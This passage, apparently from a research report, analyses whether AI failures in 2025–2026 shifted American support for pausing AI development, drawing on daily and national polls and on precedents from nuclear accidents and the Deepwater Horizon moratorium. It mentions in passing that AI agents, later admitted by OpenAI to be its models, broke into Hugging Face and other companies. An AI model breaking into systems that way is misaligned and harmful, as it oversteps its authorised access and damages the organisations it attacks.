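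The paper gives ranges that are too narrow for its 30-day averages. For the first 30 days the range is 0.94 to 1.03, or about 0.05 either side. Its comparison of men and women makes it possible to check this. The range for the difference between 3,829 men and 4,631 women is 0.60 to 0.74, which implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.64. Thirty days of 11 people make 330 answers, so the margin on their average should be

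$$1.96 \times \frac{1.64}{\sqrt{330}} \approx 0.18$$

which is about four times as wide as the published range. The overall fall survives this correction, since the margin on a difference between two such averages is 0.25 and support fell by 0.53. But a movement of 0.1 or 0.2 between one month and the next means very little, even if it looks clear on a graph. The average for a single day has a margin of almost a full point.

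The sample is also not fully representative. People who answer surveys online for pay probably use computers more than most Americans, and some may see AI as competition for that kind of work. If the mix of people on Prolific changed over the two years, the average could move without any change in national opinion.

### Did a failure cause the turn in 2025?

No failure discussed so far happened at the right time to explain the turn. Its estimated date has a standard error of 19 days, so it probably came between 12 March and 25 May 2025. The news stories about chatbots and suicide became prominent only in late August, and the Hugging Face break-in came almost a year after that.

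Almost any ten-week period will include some AI failure. In 2026 the AI Incident Database was adding nearly one a day. So a match in dates would be weak evidence unless many people had heard of the failure. It would be stronger if some of them also mentioned the failure when Jones asked them to explain their answers.

Support declined for more than a year, which is not what one would expect from a single event. News of a failure should change opinion most in the first days or weeks, while people are hearing about it. An event might start a long decline by prompting journalists to look for similar stories, but much of the effect would then come from the later stories. Segmented regression could also have missed a small drop in spring 2025. It is poorly suited to finding sudden drops because it usually makes the lines before and after the breakpoint meet.

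### How large a jump the daily survey could detect

Suppose that a researcher compares the 60 days before a failure with the 60 days after it. Each period contains 660 people. For an 80% chance of detecting a change, it would have to be at least

$$2.8 \times 1.64 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{660}} \approx 0.25$$

points on Jones's scale. That is as if a quarter of the population had suddenly moved one step down, for example from "agree" to "somewhat agree".

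Support was already falling by 0.98 points a year, so it would have dropped by 0.16 points between the midpoints of the two periods even if nothing had failed. Attributing the whole fall to a break-in without adjusting for this trend would overstate the break-in's effect by that amount.

By coincidence, the studies of trust also suggested that a failure might change support for slowing AI by roughly 0.16 points. If that very rough estimate is close, a marked loss of trust in one system would change opinion about as much as two months of the existing trend. Detecting a jump that small would take about 1,640 people before the failure and as many after it, or roughly five months of Jones's survey each time. Many other events during those ten months could also affect opinion.

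Jones planned to continue until at least June 2027, and he publishes the answers online every day, so other researchers can test for an effect of the 2026 break-ins. Before the break-ins, he recorded a prediction that average support would be +0.01 in December 2026 and negative in 2027. Extending his estimated rate of decline from the last 30 days gives about −0.11 for mid-December. A month of answers has a margin of error of about 0.17, so a December average below roughly −0.3 would suggest that support had fallen faster than before. An average near zero would make a large, lasting effect of the break-ins unlikely, unless something else had slowed the decline.

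The paper also states that rapid AI development has "*not yet* engendered a desire to pause". Its survey question cannot show that, because people who somewhat agree that AI should develop further may still want a pause first.

### Little change in trust or general concern

Other repeated questions showed much less movement in the year before the break-ins. In June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and a year later 52% were (Pew Research Center, 2026). The later survey included 3,488 people and ended on 28 June 2026, before the first break-in. Sampling error could produce a change of about 2 points with samples of that size.

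This is hard to reconcile with a fall of nearly a point on Jones's scale over a similar period. People may have kept much the same feelings about AI in daily life while turning against building more of it. Or opinion may have changed more among Prolific users than in the country as a whole. The second possibility is a good reason to rely more on Jones's date for the turn than on his rate of decline.

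Trust in AI also stayed level. In a spring 2026 survey of 1,099 adult citizens (YouGov, 2026), 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, and 23% to make ethical decisions. YouGov had found 48% and 23% about a year earlier. If AI failures had been reducing support for development by making people trust AI less, these figures should have fallen. Jones's decline therefore seems to have other causes, unless Prolific users lost trust while other people did not.

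Quinnipiac University (2025) likewise found low trust in April 2025, when 22% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March 2026 report on its next AI poll, found that more people than before thought AI did more harm than good in daily life and education, although more people were also using it. Both polls were again taken before July.

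Pollsters asked one question about trust in AI both before and after the Hugging Face break-in. In the poll that ended on 1 June, 75% of adult citizens did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 7% did. In late July, YouGov found that 73% did not and 11% did. If the claim were right, trust should have fallen, but it did not. However, so few people trusted AI to make ethical decisions before the break-in that a failure could hardly have reduced the number much. Trust in the accuracy of AI has more room to fall, but an agent breaking into a company gives people little reason to doubt the information AI gives them.

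Small changes in answers to a repeated question can also be mistaken for shifts in opinion. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a growing belief that the federal government cannot regulate AI properly, because confidence that it can fell from 39% in a 2023 Fox News poll to 36% in January 2026. If both polls had margins of error of about 3 points, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points, so confidence may not have changed.

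### Asking the same people again

Small changes between polls are easier to interpret when both polls interview the same people, because chance differences in who was picked can't explain the changes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American adults about AI in February and March. Of the 1,320 it surveyed in June and July, 1,241 had also taken part in the earlier survey.

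Each survey has a margin of about 3.5 points. With entirely different people in the two samples, the margin on a change would be 4.9 points. With the same people, it is roughly

$$3.5 \times \sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. If it were 0.7, an invented but reasonable figure, the margin on a change would be 2.7 points. Such a survey could therefore detect changes that two Economist/YouGov polls would probably miss.

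The summer survey mostly took place before the attack became public, so it serves as a baseline rather than a test of how the attack affected opinion. Annenberg interviewed about half of its respondents on 16–28 June and the other half on 7–19 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so only the last four days of interviews could have captured any reaction. OpenAI had not yet admitted that its models were responsible, so that admission did not cause any change in opinion between winter and summer. Surveying the same people again could show how many of those who were content with AI in June had since become worried, and whether they had heard of the break-ins.

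### Jobs and electricity

People who fear losing work to AI tend to be more pessimistic about it. YouGov reports that in the May poll, 74% of people who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their families depended on were pessimistic about its long-term effects, compared with 35% of those who were not worried at all. In September, CBS News also found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways.

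Worry about jobs could also help explain who turned against AI development. Jones found that support fell faster among younger people, by an estimated 0.37 points or so more per year for a 25-year-old than for a 65-year-old. Young adults are also more likely to fear for work they rely on. In YouGov's May poll, 60% of those under 30 were at least somewhat worried about this.

But CBS News calls worry about jobs a long-standing concern, so it cannot by itself explain why support began to fall in 2025. Either the worry grew after April 2025 or people began to give it more weight when judging AI as a whole. People may also expect job losses because they are already gloomy about AI, rather than the reverse.

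There is better evidence of a growing worry about electricity and water. Jones invited people to explain their answers in a few sentences, and 5,965 did. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity rose about 6.5-fold each year. As a hypothetical example, if 1% of explanations mentioned them at first, about 6% would a year later. Support was falling over the same period.

These concerns were already common nationally by early 2026. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. By the start of June, 60% of adult citizens and 52% of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their community, according to YouGov.

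Even so, data centres are unlikely to explain most of the fall in enthusiasm in Jones's survey. If only a small share of people mention electricity or water when asked for their reasons, the others must have had different reasons or not written theirs down. People also tend to explain an opinion with whatever they have recently read, so someone who already disliked AI may have complained about stolen art in 2024 and electricity bills in 2026.

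### Warnings from executives, and politics

Executives' warnings plausibly explain the rise in worry between July and October. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll soon afterwards, most Americans said they had followed news of such calls. Worry was no higher in late July than in June, despite OpenAI's admission, but it was higher three weeks after Amodei's essay. However, METR's review, several more break-ins and weeks of midterm campaigning also came between the July and October polls.

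The failures may also have prompted some of the warnings. Hendrix describes the calls for a slower pace as following the break-ins. If the break-ins helped persuade executives to speak out, and the executives then persuaded the public, the failures affected opinion indirectly. In that case, statistically removing the effect of the warnings would also remove part of the effect of the failures. If the executives had planned to speak anyway, it would be right to remove the effect of the warnings. Polls alone cannot show which happened.

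Party politics may partly explain both the 2025 decline and the wider gap in 2026. In Jones's survey, Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats in December 2024, a month after their party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their party holds power. If he is right, Democrats' support for AI should recover somewhat when their party regains power in Congress, although a Republican president who opposes restrictions may keep it down.

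Some people who say that AI is advancing too quickly may partly mean that they dislike how Trump is handling it. According to the Los Angeles Times, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in late September. Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats had been attacking the administration in the midterm campaign for resisting regulation.

But politics cannot fully explain the decline in 2025, because it occurred among men and women, young and old, and CBS found in September 2026 that optimism about AI did not closely follow party. Several modest causes probably added up. Jobs, electricity and politics are all more plausible causes of the change in 2025 than any single failure. The break-ins are one of several plausible causes of the rise in autumn 2026, but the party figures suggest that they were not the main one.

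### What an effect of failure would look like

If the break-ins changed opinion, answers should shift soon after people learned of them, and by more than the existing trend would predict. With daily data, researchers can estimate the shift using

$$y_t = a + b\,t + c\,D_t + e_t$$

where $y_t$ is average support on day $t$, $a$ is the starting level, $b$ is the existing trend and $e_t$ is random noise. $D_t$ is 0 before the news and 1 after it, so $c$ is the jump. They should estimate the trend from data after April 2025, because including the earlier rise would make the later decline look like an effect of the failure. To see whether the effect lasted, they would also let the jump shrink over time.

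Researchers should choose the date that separates "before" from "after" before looking at the results. For the Hugging Face incident, they could reasonably use the first disclosure, OpenAI's admission or METR's review. Each date they try is another chance to mistake noise for an effect. With five independent tests at the usual 95% confidence level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%.

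Comparing groups and questions would help separate the rival causes. If the break-ins changed opinion, the change should be larger among people who had heard of them, even after adjusting for how closely they follow politics, and larger for worries about control than about jobs. CBS News reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using AI to harm others. If the first worry had grown since June and the second had not, that would be clearer evidence that the break-ins had an effect than any change in opinion about the pace of development.

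A failure could also strengthen opinions without changing how many people hold them. Someone who thought in June that AI was advancing a little too quickly, and by October wanted all training to stop, would have given YouGov the same answer both times. Jones's seven-point scale can partly measure such a change, since his average falls when people go from "strongly agree" to "agree" even though they still support development. The trust questions also measure how strongly people feel. Strong distrust had hardly changed before the break-ins, with 36% not trusting AI at all to make ethical decisions in both 2025 and 2026.

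In the poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov asked whether people agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Only 7% strongly agreed and 14% somewhat agreed, while 50% disagreed and 28% were not sure. The question is well suited to measuring strength of fear, because someone horrified by the break-ins might well have moved from "not sure" to "somewhat agree", or from there to "strongly agree". Repeating it would show whether the summer's events had made catastrophe seem more likely. The focus groups reported that change, and a question about pace can easily miss it.

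## What nuclear accidents did to public opinion

Nuclear power lost public support after each of its three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Because pollsters had already been asking about nuclear power for years, it is the best-measured precedent for the claim that visible AI failure raises support for a pause. The evidence that accidents change opinion is stronger than the evidence that the change lasts. In the United States, supporters of new plants regained about half of their lost lead within nine months of Three Mile Island, and by 2025 most Americans favoured nuclear power. In a few countries, the effects on energy policy lasted longer.

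### Three Mile Island and the moratorium polls

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Some radioactive gas escaped, but the harm was too small to measure, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that activists used to argue for tighter control of a technology. Almost everyone in the country heard about the accident. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay from a Stanford research fellowship whose evidence is weak by its own account, reports that the accident took up 40% of evening television news in the first week. Less than two weeks earlier, the film *The China Syndrome* had shown a near-meltdown and a company covering it up. Some campaigners for an AI pause think the public needs to be prepared in a similar way before an AI failure.

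Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls from the months after the accident. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point shortly afterwards. The lead recovered to 19 points by August. A presidential commission published its report on the accident in late October, and opponents outnumbered supporters in two polls that autumn. By January 1980 supporters were ahead again, by 12 points. If the number of undecided people stayed the same, the fall from 26 to 12 points means that about 7 people in 100 had moved from support to opposition, since each person who switches sides changes the lead by two.

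A lead has a wider margin of error than a single percentage. For a share $F$ in favour, a share $O$ opposed and $n$ respondents, the margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{F + O - (F - O)^2}{n}}$$

If 1,000 people answered each poll and 90% had an opinion, the margin of error on the gap between support and opposition is nearly 6 points in a single poll and about 8 points for a change between two polls. So the fall from 26 to 12 was probably real, but the difference between August and January could be chance.

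Americans' answers about nuclear safety hardly changed after the accident. A week later, 30% called nuclear plants "not so safe", only 2 points more than in October 1978. Yet in three early national polls, at least half of respondents rejected the idea that the accident was a freak occurrence. The accident may have made people give more weight to a danger they already believed in. If an AI failure had the same effect, a pollster who asked only how dangerous AI is would miss it.

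After the accident, between 67 and 75% of Americans approved of a temporary moratorium on new plants until safety questions were answered. This is the closest equivalent in the nuclear polls to a pause on frontier AI, because existing plants would have kept running. Only 15 to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently and build no more, and only 21 to 26% would have opposed licensing more plants if the government insisted on better safety standards. Resources calculates that including an assurance of safety in the question could shift opposition by 40 points, far more than the accident did. It gives no earlier figure for the moratorium question, so the accident may not explain all of the support for a moratorium.

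### Opinion and orders had turned earlier

American support for nuclear power was falling before Three Mile Island. Harris polls had once found three supporters for every opponent, but by October 1978 the ratio was only two to one. That month, Harris also found for the first time that a clear majority opposed a plant in their own community, by 56% to 35%. CBS News and the New York Times repeated the question shortly after the accident and got almost the same answers.

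In 1994, the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed three decades of American polls. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) cites their review for the view that Three Mile Island reinforced a trend that began in the mid-1970s and led to an anti-nuclear majority in the 1980s. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, a later article by Rosa alone, gives the accidents a larger part. It describes a public that supported nuclear power before Three Mile Island, became ambivalent afterward and turned firmly against nuclear power after Chernobyl. The two accounts are compatible if the accidents sped up a decline in support that had already begun.

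Rosa writes that nobody had ordered a reactor in the United States since 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and AI Impacts notes that utilities had already cancelled many planned plants. The fellowship essay attributes much or all of the slowdown of the 1980s to economic trends and to regulation from the 1960s and 1970s. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power*, emphasize activists, concerned citizens and the mass media more, who they thought had taken decisions away from professionals over the previous decade. On either account, much of the cause predates the accident. Someone who knew only that American reactor orders stopped around 1979 could easily overestimate the effect of Three Mile Island, just as someone could blame the 2026 break-ins for a fall in support for AI development that began in 2025.

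Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* gives a different account, in which support for new plants took three years to drop. In 1979 there was an energy crisis and a revolution in Iran, but by 1982 people no longer saw a need for more plants. The Harris figures contradict the three-year delay, since the lead almost vanished within weeks. But the lead partly recovered, and a further fall three years later would be hard to attribute to the accident alone.

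Abroad, people took the accident seriously without always turning against nuclear power. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports large increases in opposition in Canada and Sweden, little effect in Japan and West Germany and, if anything, a decrease in France. In France, 97% of respondents had heard of the accident and 76% considered it serious or catastrophic, but opposition had been declining since 1977 and the accident did not stop that decline. Swedish opinion is less clear, because Bauer and colleagues cite a 1988 study that found a surge in support there.

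### Chernobyl and the Italian referendum

The explosion and fire at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive contamination across Europe. About 30 people died within three months. The World Health Organization estimated about 9,000 further deaths from cancer, a figure others dispute.

To compare the three accidents, Bauer and colleagues used a database of polls from up to 60 countries. They define acceptance as

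$$\text{acceptance} = \frac{\text{favour}}{\text{favour} + \text{oppose}}$$

and leave out people without an opinion. They exclude Japan from their analysis of Fukushima. Comparing the polls before and after each accident, they found a median change of −0.109 for Three Mile Island in 11 countries, −0.333 for Chernobyl in 17 and −0.165 for Fukushima in 32. It is not clear that these figures use the scale in the formula, because the paper's example, Lithuania, uses the lead of supporters over opponents. The Chernobyl figure means that 33 in 100 people with an opinion changed sides on the first scale, or about 17 on the second. On both scales its effect was twice that of Fukushima and three times that of Three Mile Island, although the countries differ.

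Much of Chernobyl's effect on public opinion faded. According to a 1989 review that Bauer and colleagues summarise, support for nuclear power across Europe recovered to its long-term trend but not to its level before the accident. The same summary links the changes in opinion to how much fallout people received, but the fellowship essay cites a 1995 study that found no such link when comparing countries. Both could be true if people in the worst-affected areas reacted more strongly than people elsewhere in the same country, while national politics accounted for most of the difference between countries.

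Chernobyl brought a lasting change of policy in Italy. A referendum in November 1987, about 18 months after the accident, led to the closure of all the country's nuclear plants. Among the 11 countries for which Bauer and colleagues had data on both Chernobyl and Fukushima, Italy reacted most strongly to both. Italian support for nuclear power climbed steeply between 1996 and 2010, after the plants had closed. An AI pause approved while alarm was high could also outlast that alarm, although one with an end date would need renewing.

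### What changed after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the reactor cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and radioactive material escaped. Between 21 March and 10 April, the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries for their current view of nuclear energy, then for their view before the earthquake. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analyses 23,331 of the answers, from 41 countries other than Japan. Recalled support from before the earthquake was 51%, and support after the accident was 46.5%. Support fell in every country except Spain, with drops ranging from 1 percentage point in Colombia to 19 in Iraq.

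These before-and-after figures come from asking each person both questions in one interview. Between the two questions, interviewers asked whether the person knew about the nuclear accident, which could have led people to exaggerate how much they had changed their minds. Bauer and colleagues also think recall overstates the change. But they estimate from polls taken at the time, in 23 countries between 1999 and 2012, that acceptance fell by about 9 points, twice the recalled change. This makes a large overstatement less likely, though it doesn't show that people understated the change, because the countries and dates differ.

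Researchers have used the same poll to reach conflicting conclusions about why some countries reacted more than others. *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2013) found that acceptance fell more where governments put pressure on the media and in countries farther from Japan. Latré and colleagues found no effect of press freedom in general and a larger fall closer to Japan. They accounted for the fact that people in one country share the same distance from Fukushima, which leaves only 41 countries to compare rather than 23,331 people. Their distance effect also disappeared when they left out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. With so few countries, any theory of which nations would react most strongly to an AI failure will be hard to test.

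Swiss researchers had a better baseline because they had surveyed people before Fukushima. Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, questioned 790 people five months before the accident and again directly after. Acceptance and trust both fell. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, followed 463 people from autumn 2010 to October 2011, seven months after the accident, and found a moderate average change in acceptance. People's earlier and later answers correlated highly, so those who were most favourable beforehand mostly remained so relative to others.

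Opinion was also stable in Britain, where Poortinga (2013) describes attitudes as "remarkably robust", but trust and support collapsed in Japan. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018) reports that many people in China whose acceptance had fallen sharply later became much more favourable again. Yet more people opposed a plant in their own city than before the accident, and people tolerated incidents less. A survey that asked only about nuclear power in general could have suggested that the effect was nearly over.

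### Distrust before the accident

People who already distrusted the nuclear industry could readily blame it when something went wrong. Polls from the 1970s show that Americans were sceptical of the industry and its regulators before Three Mile Island. During the accident, a spokesman for Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown", and soon afterwards the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said one was possible. Consistent majorities accused Metropolitan Edison of hiding the danger. Many residents who left the area said the conflicting information had made them anxious. *Nuclear reactions*, a review of the polls, describes trust in the industry after the accident as the lowest on record.

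The Swiss surveys questioned the same people before and after Fukushima, so they support this explanation better than the American polls do. Trust before the accident strongly influenced trust afterwards, and trust strongly affected how people judged the risks and benefits. Visschers and Siegrist conclude that the accident left the relations between trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptance largely unchanged. On this evidence, an accident lowers acceptance without changing how people judge the technology.

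Prior attitudes also help explain why Three Mile Island did not turn more people against nuclear power. Supporters could find the accident reassuring because nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while opponents could say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Between 1978 and mid-1979, the share of Americans who were neutral towards the anti-nuclear movement fell by 9 points, but the share who sympathized with it rose by only 4.

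Many Americans already distrust AI, so they are likely to believe the worst when a system fails. But many of them already want AI slowed down, so a failure would give fewer people reason to change their minds.

### Why Germany closed its plants

Germany decided to close all its reactors after Fukushima, and the last ones shut in 2023. Public alarm was part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason. Support for nuclear power fell by 14 points from 84% in China, and Latré and colleagues also describe a substantial fall in Russia, yet both governments kept their nuclear programmes. Switzerland decided to phase out nuclear power although opinion among Swiss respondents changed moderately.

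German opponents of nuclear power had been organising for decades before Fukushima. By 1972, German news coverage of nuclear power was mainly sceptical. The established parties were cool towards the movement at first, but it later found an ally in the new Green Party. Rosa's article, from about ten years before Fukushima, describes Germany as already actively considering a phase-out. In France, where nuclear power had similar public support, the movement had no comparable coalition or party behind it and failed to stop new plants. This comparison, which the fellowship essay takes from research on the movements of the 1970s and 1980s, suggests that organisation affected government decisions more than public opinion.

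After Fukushima, many German newspaper articles discussed what the accident meant for their own country, which British papers did less often. The British government and industry agreed on a public relations strategy to keep the accident from undermining support for new reactors. In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018) compared 12 countries to find out when such events change policy. According to Bauer and colleagues' summary of the study, policy changed only where several conditions together had made the situation "ripe for change".

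China came closest to what campaigners want for frontier AI. Its government suspended construction of new plants until it had new safety rules. It also inspected existing reactors more often, but its general policy remained favourable to nuclear power. The suspension is a good example of a temporary pause after an accident, but it did not depend on an anti-nuclear party or a referendum, so it is weak evidence that the public can force a government to act.

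American campaigners for an AI pause have allies in Congress but no party of their own. The German and French evidence suggests that another serious failure would affect policy more if supporters of a pause had already built a coalition. The fellowship essay proposes allying with people worried about discrimination and unemployment, but warns that this could make the cause look left-wing and put off conservatives.

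### The return of support

American opinion has moved a long way in both directions since Three Mile Island, sometimes without a new accident. After Fukushima, Harris found the public split 41% to 39% on building more plants, with 20% unsure (PR Newswire, *Recent Crisis in Japan Has Had Little Impact on Americans' Views*). Five years later, Gallup found a majority against nuclear energy for the first time since it began asking in 1994 (Common Dreams, 2016). Opposition had risen 11 points in a year, more than the net rise in the nine months after Three Mile Island. Support fell 15 points among Republicans and 8 among Democrats.

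*2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) found that 72% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in June 2025 and only 6% strongly opposed it. The table compares these figures with earlier ones, including a 1976 poll reported in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*.

| Date | Pollster and question | In favour | Against | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
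| 1976 | Cambridge Reports: building more plants | 48% | 31% | HuffPost |
| 1979, after Three Mile Island | Harris: nuclear power | 47% | 45% | PR Newswire |
| March 1999 | National poll: building more plants | 26% | 60% | Rosa |
| 2015 | Gallup: nuclear energy for electricity | 51% | 43% | Common Dreams |
| 2016 | Gallup: nuclear energy for electricity | 44% | 54% | Common Dreams |
| June 2025 | Bisconti: nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity | 72% | 28% | Bisconti |

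The rise from 26% in 1999 to 72% in 2025 overstates the recovery. Bauer and colleagues note that people answer less favourably when pollsters ask about building new plants than when they ask about nuclear energy in general. Bisconti's wording is mild, and since its two figures add up to 100%, it seems to offer no option for people without an opinion. The change within Bisconti's own series is better evidence, since supporters and opponents were about even four decades earlier.

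People's sense that they needed nuclear power probably explains much of the recovery. In 1979, only 25% of respondents to a CBS News–New York Times poll preferred nuclear power to burning coal. Most people also preferred other energy sources, unless the alternative was paying more for imported oil. In March 1999, when a pollster suggested nuclear power as an answer to climate change, 55% still opposed it and 42% favoured it. In 2021, as concern about the climate grew, the share of Americans who gave nuclear plants a high safety rating rose from 47% to 57% in a year. Bisconti Research's *May 2021 National Public Opinion Survey* (2021) calls this the first significant improvement since Fukushima, and says that people's views of nuclear safety have historically depended on how much they think they need the energy.

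Press coverage can recover too. In Switzerland, according to *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, attention to the drawbacks of nuclear power remained high, but coverage of its benefits returned to about its level before the accident. For AI, a medical breakthrough or a Chinese lead in the technology might make people feel that they need better models and make them more willing to overlook an earlier failure. Widespread job losses could have the opposite effect.

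### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Few people understand nuclear power or frontier AI, and both depend on experts whose assurances the public can't check. Like the Hugging Face break-in, Three Mile Island alarmed people because the operators had lost control, even though it killed nobody. Polls about a nuclear moratorium after 1979 also resemble the AI polls of September 2026, in which far more people supported stopping development when the question tied the stop to a safety evaluation.

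But almost everyone heard about Three Mile Island, while most participants in the August 2026 focus groups had not heard about the Hugging Face break-in. An AI failure that so few people heard about would change national opinion less, even if it alarmed those people just as much.

People who live near nuclear plants can also obstruct the technology even when the country as a whole supports it. An AI model has no neighbours except those of its data centres, and a company can move the training elsewhere.

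People use electricity every day but rarely know which plant it comes from, so they would hardly notice a reactor closing if other plants replaced it. Chatbot users would notice at once if they lost their chatbot. A pause on new models would let them keep it, but people who find AI useful may want the next version in a way that few people ever wanted another reactor.

Nuclear accidents are also easy to recognise as the same kind of event, because each time a reactor fails and radiation may escape, people remember the last accident. Countries that reacted more strongly to Chernobyl also tended to react more strongly to Fukushima 25 years later, with a correlation of 0.84 across 11 countries. With so few countries, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.96, and Italy's strong reactions to both accidents may account for part of the correlation. The reactions to Three Mile Island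 and Chernobyl were almost unrelated, so memory does not always carry over from one accident to the next. It may carry over even less for AI, because a false citation, a death after conversations with a chatbot and a break-in by AI agents have little in common except the technology.

The public also had more time to act against nuclear power. A plant needs a site, a licence and years of construction, so opponents can still stop it long after an accident has changed people's minds. An AI company can train and release its next model while legislators are still holding hearings about the previous one.

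## What accidents in other technologies did to public opinion

An oil spill, a fatal crash involving a self-driving car and the loss of a space shuttle each led to a pause. The public's reaction ranged from a 19-point fall in support for offshore drilling to little or no change in support for the shuttle. Those who ordered the pauses did not wait for the public to demand them. In 1974, molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments although no accident had happened.

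### Support for drilling after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil escaped from the well for about three months. Pew Research Center had been asking since 2008 whether people favoured more offshore drilling in American waters, so its *Support for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling Rebounds* (2011) can compare support before and after the explosion. Support was 63% in early February 2010 and 54% in early May, less than three weeks after the explosion. It fell to 44% in mid-June, then recovered to 51% in October and 57% in March 2011. The March poll had 1,004 respondents and a margin of error of 4 points.

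Other pollsters found a similar rebound in support for drilling after the BP spill. YouGov's *One Year After the BP Oil Spill, Americans Are Ready to Drill* (2011) puts support at 62% before the spill, 44% in June 2010 and 57% in April 2011. In Gallup's *U.S. Oil Drilling Gains Favor With Americans* (2011), support rose from 50% in May 2010 to 60% in March 2011.

Measured from February's level, Pew's figures show a loss of 19 points in June, 12 in October and 6 in March. If the loss shrank at a steady rate over those nine months, it halved about every

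$$9 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(19/6)} \approx 5.4$$

months. At that rate, an AI failure that raised support for a pause by 10 points in July would leave a rise of about 5 points by mid-December. The rate is very approximate, because the margin on a difference between two of these polls is about 5.7 points. Rising fuel prices also helped drilling regain support, according to both Pew and Gallup, so the memory of the spill may have faded more slowly than the figures suggest.

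The Deepwater Horizon spill reduced strong support for offshore drilling more than it increased opposition. An online panel run for the Associated Press and Yahoo asked largely the same people the same question in September 2008 and again in September and October 2010. The share who strongly favoured drilling off the American coast fell from 44% to 20%, while the share who opposed it rose from 24% to 35%. Fuel was unusually expensive in 2008, which probably accounts for some of the change. But CNN polls reported by Grist (2010) suggest that opinion also hardened during the spill. Strong opposition to more drilling was 13% in August 2008, 25% in May 2010 and 34% in mid-June.

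People whose local economy depended on offshore oil reacted differently. In the 2008 panel interviews, they were no more favourable to drilling than other people with similar politics. By autumn 2010 they were clearly more favourable, presumably because the spill had made new restrictions likely and they feared for local jobs. If an AI failure made a pause seem likely, people whose work or savings depend on AI companies could similarly come to oppose it.

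Pew's polls may also show spillover. Support for promoting nuclear power fell from 52% in February 2010 to 45% in May, although no nuclear plant had failed. But support had also been 45% in April 2009, so February's figure may just have been unusually high.

### What people thought of the drilling moratorium

In May 2010, the Obama administration imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf so it could introduce new safety measures. After a court rejected the order, the administration issued a new one in July, then lifted the ban on 12 October. The moratorium is a close parallel to a pause on frontier AI because it was temporary, tied to safety, and limited to the most hazardous part of an industry.

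Polls on the deepwater drilling moratorium disagreed. In an ABC News and Washington Post poll of 1,288 adults on 7–11 July, 56% supported "the current six-month ban" while the authorities investigated the spill, and 39% opposed it. But in a Bloomberg poll on 9–12 July, 73% called a ban unnecessary and described the spill as a "freak accident", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *73% of Americans oppose deepwater drilling ban*.

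Mother Jones' *Bloomberg's Bad Oil Drilling Poll* (2010) called the reporting of this result "stunningly bad journalism", because the government had ordered only a temporary halt pending a safety review. The figures for Democrats suggest that the criticism was fair. *Poll* (Van Ryan, 2010), a post for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby group, reports that 65% of Democrats in Bloomberg's survey opposed the ban. A month later, in Gallup's *Americans Divided About Future Gulf Drilling* (2010), 64% of Democrats opposed lifting the moratorium. So many Democrats are very unlikely to have changed their minds in a month when BP had stopped the leak and the danger seemed to be passing. More likely, many people rejected a ban on drilling but accepted a temporary halt.

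By then, Ted Poe, a Texas Republican, had already cited the disputed figure in Congress. He told the House on 15 July that 73% of Americans thought the ban unnecessary and that "you just can't hit the pause button" (Poe (2010), in *Most Americans Want to Drill in Deep Water*). An AI poll that offers only a permanent stop could damage a proposal for a temporary stop in the same way.

The 1,074 adults Gallup polled in August were evenly split on whether to keep the drilling moratorium. Some of its earlier supporters may have lost interest after BP capped the well. People had also begun to argue about the moratorium's costs, as Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts. Grist reported that Mississippi's governor, Haley Barbour, a former oil lobbyist, had said in June that the moratorium was worse than the spill.

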